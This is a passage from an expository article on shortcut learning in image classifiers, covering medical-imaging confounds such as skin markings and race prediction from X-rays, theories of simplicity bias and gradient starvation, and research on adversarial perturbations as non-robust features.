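Low-level statistics can also separate the classes. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that responded only to a chosen property, such as sharpness or contrast. Both properties predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This suggests that careful curation helps, though a collection without these two shortcuts may have others.

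In photographs of skin, the misleading cue can be the ink that surgeons use to mark a mole. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of magnified photographs, each set covering 130 skin lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that the ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores and significantly reduced its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly labels harmless.

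Ink does not make a mole malignant, so this change is an error. Heat maps of the classifier's decisions also highlighted the blue markings. The likely reason is that doctors mark suspicious moles more often than others, which would make ink a good predictor of malignancy in the training pictures. Testing a finished classifier cannot confirm this explanation, because an unfamiliar blue stain might raise the score for some other reason.

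### Race and sex

A classifier can also predict facts about a patient that doctors do not expect to find in the image. Radiologists widely believe that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). For three large collections of chest X-rays, a ResNet-34 reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection it was trained on.

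The researchers found no ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. The networks still did well on X-rays with no recorded disease (0.94) and after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove bone-density information (0.96 and 0.94).

When they trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well than the other checks. A smaller training set might account for part of that drop, but disease may also have contributed to the original performance.

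They also trained networks on filtered images. With a high-pass filter, performance stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Low-pass filtering reduced performance sharply only once the images were badly degraded. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. Networks could predict race better than chance even from images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, though their AUC was above 0.95 only at 160 by 160 pixels or more.

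This shows that the information is spread across the picture and across its frequencies, so no simple filter or crop will remove it, but it doesn't show what the information is. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier attempt, with 1,296 patients, that reached an AUC of only 0.66, which they suspect was because of how the network was trained.

A network trained to find disease may also encode race without using it. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray classifiers wrongly identified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Their results suggest one way this could happen, but they did not establish any new difference in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

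Predictions of sex are easier to interpret, because they can be checked against the patient's record and male and female bodies differ in many ways. Gichoya and colleagues cite work by Poplin and colleagues (2018), among others, on predicting sex, age and signs of heart risk from photographs of the retina. Doctors don't normally examine the retina to determine a patient's sex, but a prediction that agrees with the record is correct even if nobody can identify the feature it relied on.

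### Beer, beans and knees

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a 2024 study in which Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling argue that not every accurate prediction reveals something real about the body. They trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays, more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, came from a large American study of arthritis.

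The networks did better than they should have if knees reveal nothing about diet. Dartmouth Health calls the accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes it as moderate for the beans. Even moderate accuracy can mislead, because the same score for a disease might have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

Hill and colleagues attribute such results to differences in equipment and to markers of the clinic. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of patients drink beer at one clinic and 30% at another of equal size. A network could recognise the clinic and label everyone at the first a drinker and everyone at the second an abstainer. It would be right 65% of the time without having learned anything about knees.

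The researchers tried to remove these cues, with little success, because the networks then relied on others they had not used before. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Hill therefore argues that the burden of proof is much higher when researchers use a network to discover new patterns in medicine, and that accurate predictions alone cannot meet it.

### Testing at another hospital

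On a single dataset, the race and knee predictions look much the same, since in both cases a network predicts something that experts cannot see. Testing the network at another hospital can help to tell them apart, because a difference between patients' bodies should still be predictive there, while a token or scanner that was associated with the disease at the first hospital should not.

| Prediction | AUC on the training source | AUC elsewhere |
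|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, trained on two hospitals | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| COVID-19, two detectors | 0.992 and 0.995 | 0.76 and 0.70 |
| Race from chest X-rays | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Race from chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |

Race prediction from chest X-rays was much more robust than COVID-19 detection. It also worked when Gichoya and colleagues trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. Quirks in how particular hospitals collected their images are therefore unlikely to explain most of its accuracy.

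*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers think the networks were predicting race indirectly, through other characteristics that differed between the groups. Age and sex have known effects on the structure of the heart, so it makes sense that those predictions transferred. The result doesn't contradict the findings on X-rays, but it is a reason not to extend them to every kind of medical image.

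The outside test can miss a shortcut that comes from common medical practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with the condition already have a tube. A classifier that detects only tubes will find 80 of them at any hospital with similar practice, but it will miss the 20 untreated patients who still need a diagnosis, such as those in the emergency department.

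A patient's sex can also be a shortcut that works at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both familiar and new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both, a detector can keep some of its accuracy by recognising men. The remaining scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore still partly reflect shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

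A fall in accuracy at a second hospital can also be misleading, because a classifier that relies on genuine signs may score lower there if the cases are milder or the hospital assigns labels by different rules. At Mount Sinai, for instance, a report counted as positive even if it mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues point out that the score can also be higher at the second hospital if its labels are more accurate.

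The outside test also needs enough patients with the disease. The pneumonia network trained at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.725 in Indiana. Indiana had 39 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its score ran from 0.644 to 0.807, and the true loss could have been ten points or none.

### Medical models since 2025

Recent papers still describe these problems. *RoentMod* (2026) lists three established causes of shortcuts in chest X-ray models: markers of the hospital or ward, patient attributes such as age and sex, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. For example, an enlarged heart is more common in older adults, so a network that can estimate age can use that estimate to guess the diagnosis. The paper also says that clinics have been slow to adopt such models, partly because the models perform poorly on unfamiliar data.

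*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable COVID-19 models. It also says that more images do not necessarily help. This makes sense, because a million more X-rays from the same two sources would repeat the same correlation.

Medical developers increasingly start from large networks that others have trained, and use their output for many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that shortcuts in this output can spread to all those tasks. Given what Ramos and colleagues found in general image networks, it would be unsurprising if medical networks recorded which scanner took an image. The scanner could then become a shortcut wherever hospitals differ in both their scanners and their patients.

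Such cues are hard to find even within a single image. *Mask of Truth* (2025) masked different parts of medical images and found that classifiers could use regions with no bearing on the diagnosis. Accuracy made this clear for chest X-rays but gave no sign of a shortcut for glaucoma, an eye disease. A heat map centred on the right part of the eye did not rule out a shortcut either, because a classifier can use the wrong feature within that region.

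## Why does training favour these features over the ones people use?

Training favours features that predict the label well and are easy to extract from the pixels. In the invented dog-and-cat example, texture got the largest weight because it predicted the label best. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on stars and moons, shape, size and location all predicted the label perfectly, yet the network learned location, so predictiveness alone can't explain the choice. Some features are easier to extract than others. A lawn can be detected from the average colour of a large area, while a dog's outline changes with every pose. A network can rely on an easy feature even when it predicts the label less well than a harder one. Researchers largely agree on this but explain it in different ways.

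### A calculation with two features

Suppose outline and background both predict the label perfectly. The outline feature is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the background feature is +3 for dogs and −3 for cats. A linear classifier outputs "dog" if the weighted sum is positive. The *margin* is how far the sum lies on the correct side of zero.

Many pairs of weights give every picture a margin of 1. For example, the classifier could use only the outline, with a weight of 1, or only the background, with a weight of 1/3. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.1 for the outline and 0.3 for the background. A dog on a lawn then scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, and 0.9 of that comes from the background. A dog indoors scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier calls it a cat. The two features are equally predictive, and the label follows the background only because its values are larger.

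In a picture, a cue can be "larger" in this sense by covering more pixels. If one pixel shows the animal and nine show the lawn, and every pixel is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the smallest suitable weights are 0.1 for each pixel, so the lawn again supplies 90% of the margin.

The loss does not penalise large weights, but gradient descent, the standard training method, still produces these proportions. At each step, it changes a weight in proportion to the feature's value and to the remaining error, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If both weights start at zero, the background's weight therefore grows three times as fast as the outline's throughout training.

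Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a general version in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss brings the weights towards the same proportions as the smallest weights that give a margin of 1. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. A picture with score s on the correct side pushes the weights with a strength of about e^−s, so a picture with a score of 10 pushes about 1/150 as hard as one with a score of 5. The pictures closest to the boundary, which limit the margin, soon determine the direction of the weights. But the weights approach their final proportions very slowly, and other training methods can lead to different proportions.

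The calculation assumes no exceptions. Adding one dog indoors to the training pictures would change the smallest weights to 1 for outline and 0 for background, so the shortcut would eventually disappear. A real network, however, has thousands of other features it can use to memorise a few exceptions. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that the spurious feature keeps a substantial weight if separating the exceptions takes much smaller weights than separating the whole training set. Using the shortcut for most pictures and memorising the rest then takes smaller weights than doing without the shortcut.

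Training can favour a shortcut even when it adds no information about the label beyond what the proper feature provides. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a linear task in which the proper feature fully determines the label, and found that the largest-margin classifier still depended more on the shortcut.

How often the spurious feature disagrees with the label also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a linear model with one core and one spurious feature. The model's behaviour switched when the spurious feature's size, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeded the core feature's size, where α is the share of pictures in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If the spurious feature has size 3 and the core feature has size 1, the switch comes at α = 2/3.

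### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and the negative ones to the left. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

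In one experiment, networks trained on artificial data had one simple feature and many five-band features to learn from, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values between examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the other features changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the five-band features.

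Shah and colleagues then made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, classified these pictures perfectly but ignored the photographs. Yet one of these networks could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Their most surprising experiment used a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and banded features that were right 100% of the time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples, so the bias lowered accuracy even on the usual test. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, apparently by memorising most of the exceptions instead of learning the banded features.

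Shah and colleagues also proved, for a small network, that training favours a simple feature over a banded one even when the gap between the classes is much narrower along the simple feature. If size alone mattered, training would favour the banded feature. A network that used every feature would have a much larger margin, but the result does not contradict the theorem about gradient descent, because that theorem concerns linear classifiers. The comparable results for networks concern the margin in the features that the network computes, which can be large while the margin in the pixels is small.

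The banded features are very artificial, and nobody has counted how many pieces a boundary needs to separate dogs from cats by outline. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features are simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition and analysis, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation

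Another explanation is that a network may stop learning once it has found one good feature. The push on every weight is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the network is guessing between two labels and 0.01 when p reaches 0.99. If the background brings p to 0.99 for most pictures, the push to learn the outline from those pictures falls to a fiftieth of what it was. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for a similar effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

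Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a more general definition in *Gradient Starvation*, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two linked features of unequal strength when the network is so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights.

One experiment demonstrated the effect with points in a plane, arranged so that the best boundary between the two classes was curved. Moving the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, made a network ignore the vertical direction almost completely. Training for longer or changing the architecture or optimiser didn't help.

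Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures, so even an ideal classifier would have relied on it. In the test pictures, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, where guessing would score 50%.

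The better evidence for starvation comes from adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too certain. The penalty raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour but also used the shape. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions, so the result shows that the network could learn both features but doesn't measure how well the penalty would work in practice.

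Şirin and colleagues attribute their networks' reliance on gradual changes in brightness to gradient starvation, meaning that once a network has learned to use these changes, it gains little from learning finer patterns.

Starvation is not always harmful. As Pezeshki and colleagues point out, it can prevent overfitting when the strongest feature also works on new pictures.

### Trading predictiveness against ease

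In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how accurate a feature was separately from how easy it was to extract, which they call *availability*. Each artificial example combined a core feature, which was right 90% of the time, with a shortcut that was usually less accurate. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values, then compared each network's reliance on it with that of the best possible classifier, since a less accurate feature can be worth using when it adds information.

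Networks relied more on the feature that was easier to extract from the input when both features were equally accurate, and sometimes even when the easier one was less accurate. In one setting, this easier feature, the shortcut, was right 85% of the time and its values were 64 times as large as the other feature's. Deeper networks relied on the shortcut more.

A factor of 64 is extreme, but in pictures a factor of four was enough. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour predicted the label more accurately. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a picture than the object does.

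They also trained networks on Waterbirds, where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. These changes left predictiveness the same, so the recovery is fairly direct evidence that ease of extraction matters in realistic pictures too.

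Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little bias, whereas the linear classifier in the two-feature example relies heavily on the larger feature. The results differ because the classes overlap in their data but not in the example. When classes overlap, the loss has a best set of weights, and a linear model can reach it by giving a feature a third of the weight if it is three times as large. If the classes separate perfectly, no set of weights is best, and the relative sizes of the weights depend on the path gradient descent takes.

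They also derive a theoretical result for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value when its size is multiplied by its class separation. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time than to a feature that is right 90% of the time if the shortcut is more than about 1.24 times as large. But the proof uses several approximations, and the preference first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result indicates the direction of the bias, not its strength.

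### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Many different classifiers can score equally well on the usual test, a situation known as *underspecification*, and chance may decide which one a developer gets. The accounts above all suggest instead that training should lead to the same feature each time.

In the two-feature example, one classifier might start with weights of 0 for both features and another with 2 for outline and 0 for background. Training adds three times as much to the background weight as to the outline weight in each. By the time both give a dog on a lawn a probability of 0.98, the outline and background weights are 0.4 and 1.2 in the first classifier and 2.2 and 0.6 in the second. Both do equally well on the training pictures, but the first labels a dog indoors as a cat, while the second labels it correctly. Further training would eventually make the second classifier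 rely mainly on the background too.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this in real classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

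| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures barely helped to predict which of them would do well on pixelated ones. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of those in the last row.

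The researchers saw a similar pattern in ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease. The networks differed only in their random seed, and their AUC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which a spurious feature improves the test score, such as surgical ink on suspicious moles. Every training run should learn to use the ink, but runs can differ when several features work equally well. A network probably learns a feature reliably when it is far easier to learn than the others, while chance matters more when several are about equally easy. That would reconcile their results with simplicity bias. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because it measured accuracy on altered pictures rather than which features each network used.

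### Would more data or a larger network help?

Shah and colleagues' networks had enough examples to learn the complex features but still did not use them, so more of the same data would probably not have helped. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) predicts that more data helps only under certain conditions. It treats learning as compression and scores a rule by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its mistakes.

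Suppose, with invented figures, that a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while an outline rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Correcting the background rule's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per picture, compared with 0.08 for the outline rule. The outline rule therefore needs 0.39 fewer bits per picture, which makes up for its extra 900 bits after about 2,300 pictures. But if the background rule is also right 99% of the time, the outline rule gives a longer total description no matter how many pictures there are.

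Under this theory, more data can also do harm, because it can make it worthwhile to learn a complicated cue that is specific to the training environment. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks changed features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark. The theory also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that more pictures hardly reduced the effect of backgrounds, since the extra pictures presumably contained the same correlations.

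*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that starvation can eventually work against a shortcut, because the pictures that don't fit it come to supply most of the push. Suppose that a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on 990 pictures that fit the shortcut and 0.001 on ten that don't. Those ten are 1% of the pictures but supply 91% of the total push. A capable network may then learn the proper feature, or it may just memorise the ten pictures, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did.

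Evidence on network size is mixed. Greater depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' artificial task, but BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on altered pictures. BiT was also trained on far more data, so its size may not explain the higher accuracy, and its results still varied with the seed.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers made poor use of extra capacity under distribution shift. It proposes generative classifiers, which model what examples of each class look like and pick the label that best accounts for a new example. Larger generative classifiers did better on satellite images and online comments, but on microscope slides from an unfamiliar hospital, a smaller one beat one 5.5 times its size, probably because the larger one had overfitted the limited training data.

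### The optimiser or the architecture?

If gradient descent causes the bias, another optimiser might reduce it. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. On an artificial task, a small network learned a straight boundary when trained with gradient descent and a curved one, closer to the best possible, when trained with Adam. The study also found that Adam made networks more robust to spurious features. But Adam had not helped in Pezeshki and colleagues' earlier experiment with points in a plane, so the benefit depends on the task.

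*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to pictures of handwritten digits and compared stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of pictures at each step, with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at a more even rate. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the stronger digit feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A bias towards strong features therefore helps when the strongest feature is the right one.

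The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects which features a classifier relies on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that higher rates reduced reliance on background and texture, including in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For natural photographs, the researchers inferred this from maps of which pixels influenced the answer, which is less direct than changing the background and checking whether the label changes.

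Part of the bias seems to exist before training begins. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) found that common network designs favour simple functions even when their weights are random. It traced this preference to ReLUs and other standard components, and showed that different components can favour more complex functions. The training method can also matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in one simplified model, matrix factorisation, a network that is wide relative to its depth needs gradient descent to do well on new data. Design and training method may both contribute, in proportions that depend on the network.

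Removing the simplicity bias altogether could make image classifiers worse. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for replacements for ReLU suited to particular tasks. For several tasks, the best replacement favoured more complex functions, but for image classification it was nearly identical to ReLU or a close variant of it.

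## Do adversarial perturbations change real features of the data?

Adversarial perturbations are small, computed changes to pixels that change a classifier's label but leave the object looking the same to people. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the perturbations often change faint patterns that do predict the label in ordinary photographs. If so, a classifier learns these patterns for the same reason that it learns fur and outlines. Many researchers had instead thought of the resulting mistakes as faults that better classifiers would not have. Later experiments support Ilyas and colleagues' explanation for many perturbations, but others rely on a fault in one particular network.

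### How weak signals add up

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. Suppose that each number tends to be 0.05 above average in pictures of dogs and 0.05 below average in pictures of cats, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. One number alone is nearly useless, since a classifier that labels a picture "dog" whenever that number is above average is right 52% of the time.

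The average of all 3,072 numbers still shifts by 0.05, but the standard deviation of its noise is smaller by a factor of √3,072 (about 55), at 0.018. A classifier that labels pictures by the sign of the average is right for 99.7% of them, and no other rule does better on these data.

Now suppose an attacker lowers every number by 0.1 in the dog pictures and raises every number by 0.1 in the cat pictures. This change is a tenth of the noise in each number, but it moves a typical dog's average from 0.05 to −0.05, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 99.7% to 0.3%. If the attacker moved each number up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically move the average by about 0.002. Attackers find the harmful direction by calculating how the loss changes with each pixel value.

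The classifier in this example already uses the best rule for ordinary pictures, so it has no fault to repair. The rule is fragile because the shift in each number is smaller than the change the attacker can make.

### Robust features and adversarial training

Ilyas and colleagues define these ideas for a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. They scale each feature f so that its value f(x) averages 0 over all pictures x and its square averages 1. The feature is *ρ-useful* if its average agreement with the label is at least ρ, a number greater than 0:

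E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

Here E is the average over pictures. The feature is *γ-robustly useful* if the agreement is still at least γ after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary pictures, but the worst permitted changes make its agreement with the label negative. The pixel average in the example is non-robust because, after scaling, its agreement with the label is 0.94 on ordinary pictures and −0.94 under attack.

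Ordinary training minimises the loss E[L(x, y)], which does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. *Adversarial training* distinguishes them by minimising E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)]. At each step, the training program searches for the permitted change δ to each picture that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures. Relying on a feature that an attacker can reverse therefore raises this loss on balance.

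Suppose that a classifier could also tell the dogs from the cats by their outlines with 90% accuracy, and that no permitted change can alter the outlines. Adversarial training would lead the classifier to use the outline and ignore the pixel average. Its accuracy would then be 90% with or without an attack, instead of 99.7% without one and 0.3% with one. On this account, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy because the classifier gives up a predictive feature.

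*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%, but raised its accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6% when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels (8/255).

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that adversarial training reduces the weight of fragile patterns in a simple case where each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Without adversarial training, the best classifier weights each direction in the data by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. A direction with very little variance can therefore get a large weight even if the classes differ only slightly along it, and a small perturbation is then enough to change the predicted class.

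For small permitted changes, adversarial training learns the same class averages as standard training but replaces each variance v with v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4), where λ depends on the size of the permitted changes. If 1/λ is 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier's weight on the low-variance direction, which is the fragile one, falls to about a fourteenth of its original value, while its weight on the other direction falls only to 84%.

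### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

These definitions leave open whether real photographs contain non-robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues tested this. They trained an ordinary classifier, chose a target label for every training picture, and perturbed each picture so that the classifier would give it that label. On CIFAR-10, they limited the perturbation's total length √(Σδ²) to 0.5, where δ is the change in each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about two of the 256 brightness levels, so a dog with the target "cat" still looks like a dog.

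The researchers then replaced the true labels with the targets. The dog now had the label "cat", and most of the collection would look mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures in the usual way and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. In one version they chose the targets at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that gave all dogs, for example, the same target. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes.

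| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine classes. The perturbations apparently contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class. If they had only exploited faults in the first network, the new network would have learned to associate "cat" with a meaningless pattern that ordinary pictures of cats do not contain, and this would not have helped on the test.

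The result with fixed targets is lower, but it is stronger evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why using the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. If the targets are random, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. Perturbing these pictures towards "cat" raises the average to 0.1. A network could learn from this that high values go with "cat", which is true of ordinary pictures. Its accuracy would then come from a robust feature that had leaked into the perturbations.

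Suppose the fixed rule swaps the two labels. Every picture labeled "cat" then shows a dog, and the feature is about −0.9 even after the perturbation. A network that learns from this feature will label ordinary dogs as cats. Robust features therefore lower the network's test accuracy when the targets are fixed, so they cannot explain the 43.7%.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage using ten features from a robust linear classifier, each a weighted sum of pixel values. A perturbation of length ε can change such a sum by at most ε times the length of its weight vector, so Goh could prove that the features were robust. Goh then trained a linear classifier on the perturbed pictures using only these ten features. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was 23.5% after training with random targets and 6.8% after training with fixed ones.

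Some of the 63.3% therefore comes from leakage. The amount may be larger than Goh's test suggests, because a deep network can also use robust features that are not simple sums. With fixed targets, the ten features did worse than guessing, as expected from the swapped-label example.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network was copying the first one, a process called distillation. The first network guided the perturbations, so they carry information about how it classifies pictures. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but they point out that copying useless features would not help the new network classify ordinary pictures, so the copied features must be predictive.

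Non-robust features could also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another network of a different design. If both networks learned the same fragile pattern, reversing it would mislead both. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the fixed-target pictures, the designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's perturbations, as this explanation predicts.

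### Perturbations that teach nothing

An attacker can also find perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful. An ordinary attack changes the pixels step by step to lower L(f, x, t), the loss of the network f on picture x with the target label t. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, added a second term, so that the attack minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y),

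where y is the true label and the f_i are ten other networks. The perturbation has to fool f while the ten others go on recognising the object. All the networks were ResNet-18s, but they started from different random weights.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks, using the next class in the list as each picture's target. One version let each pixel value change by up to 8/255, and the other limited the total length of the change to 2.5. A network that relies only on what the training pictures visibly show will learn to label ordinary pictures as the next class too. The table gives percentages.

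| Limit | Attack | Attack also fools a new network | Trained network gives the true label | Trained network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per value | Ordinary | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| 8/255 per value | Nakkiran's | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Length 2.5 | Ordinary | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Length 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Both attacks fooled f more than 98% of the time. But Nakkiran's perturbations hardly ever fooled a new network, and a network trained on them mostly learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels. These perturbations therefore exploited faults in f rather than real features of the data.

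The table also shows a case where the visible objects influenced the trained network more than the non-robust features did. With the ordinary attack at 8/255, the network gave the shifted label more often than the true one. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite result for their own networks. Which influence is stronger probably depends on the kind and size of the perturbations.

Nakkiran also built a task that seems to contain no fragile pattern. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a simple linear rule can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its classification of almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass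 through the training pictures produced a robust network, so fitting the wrong labels later in training seems to have made the first network fragile.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these examples but claim that repairing every fault would still leave a classifier vulnerable if it had learned non-robust features. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial perturbations cannot exploit faults, or that the data alone cause the problem. They also note that Nakkiran's perturbations neither fool other networks nor teach them anything, which fits their explanation of why other perturbations do both.

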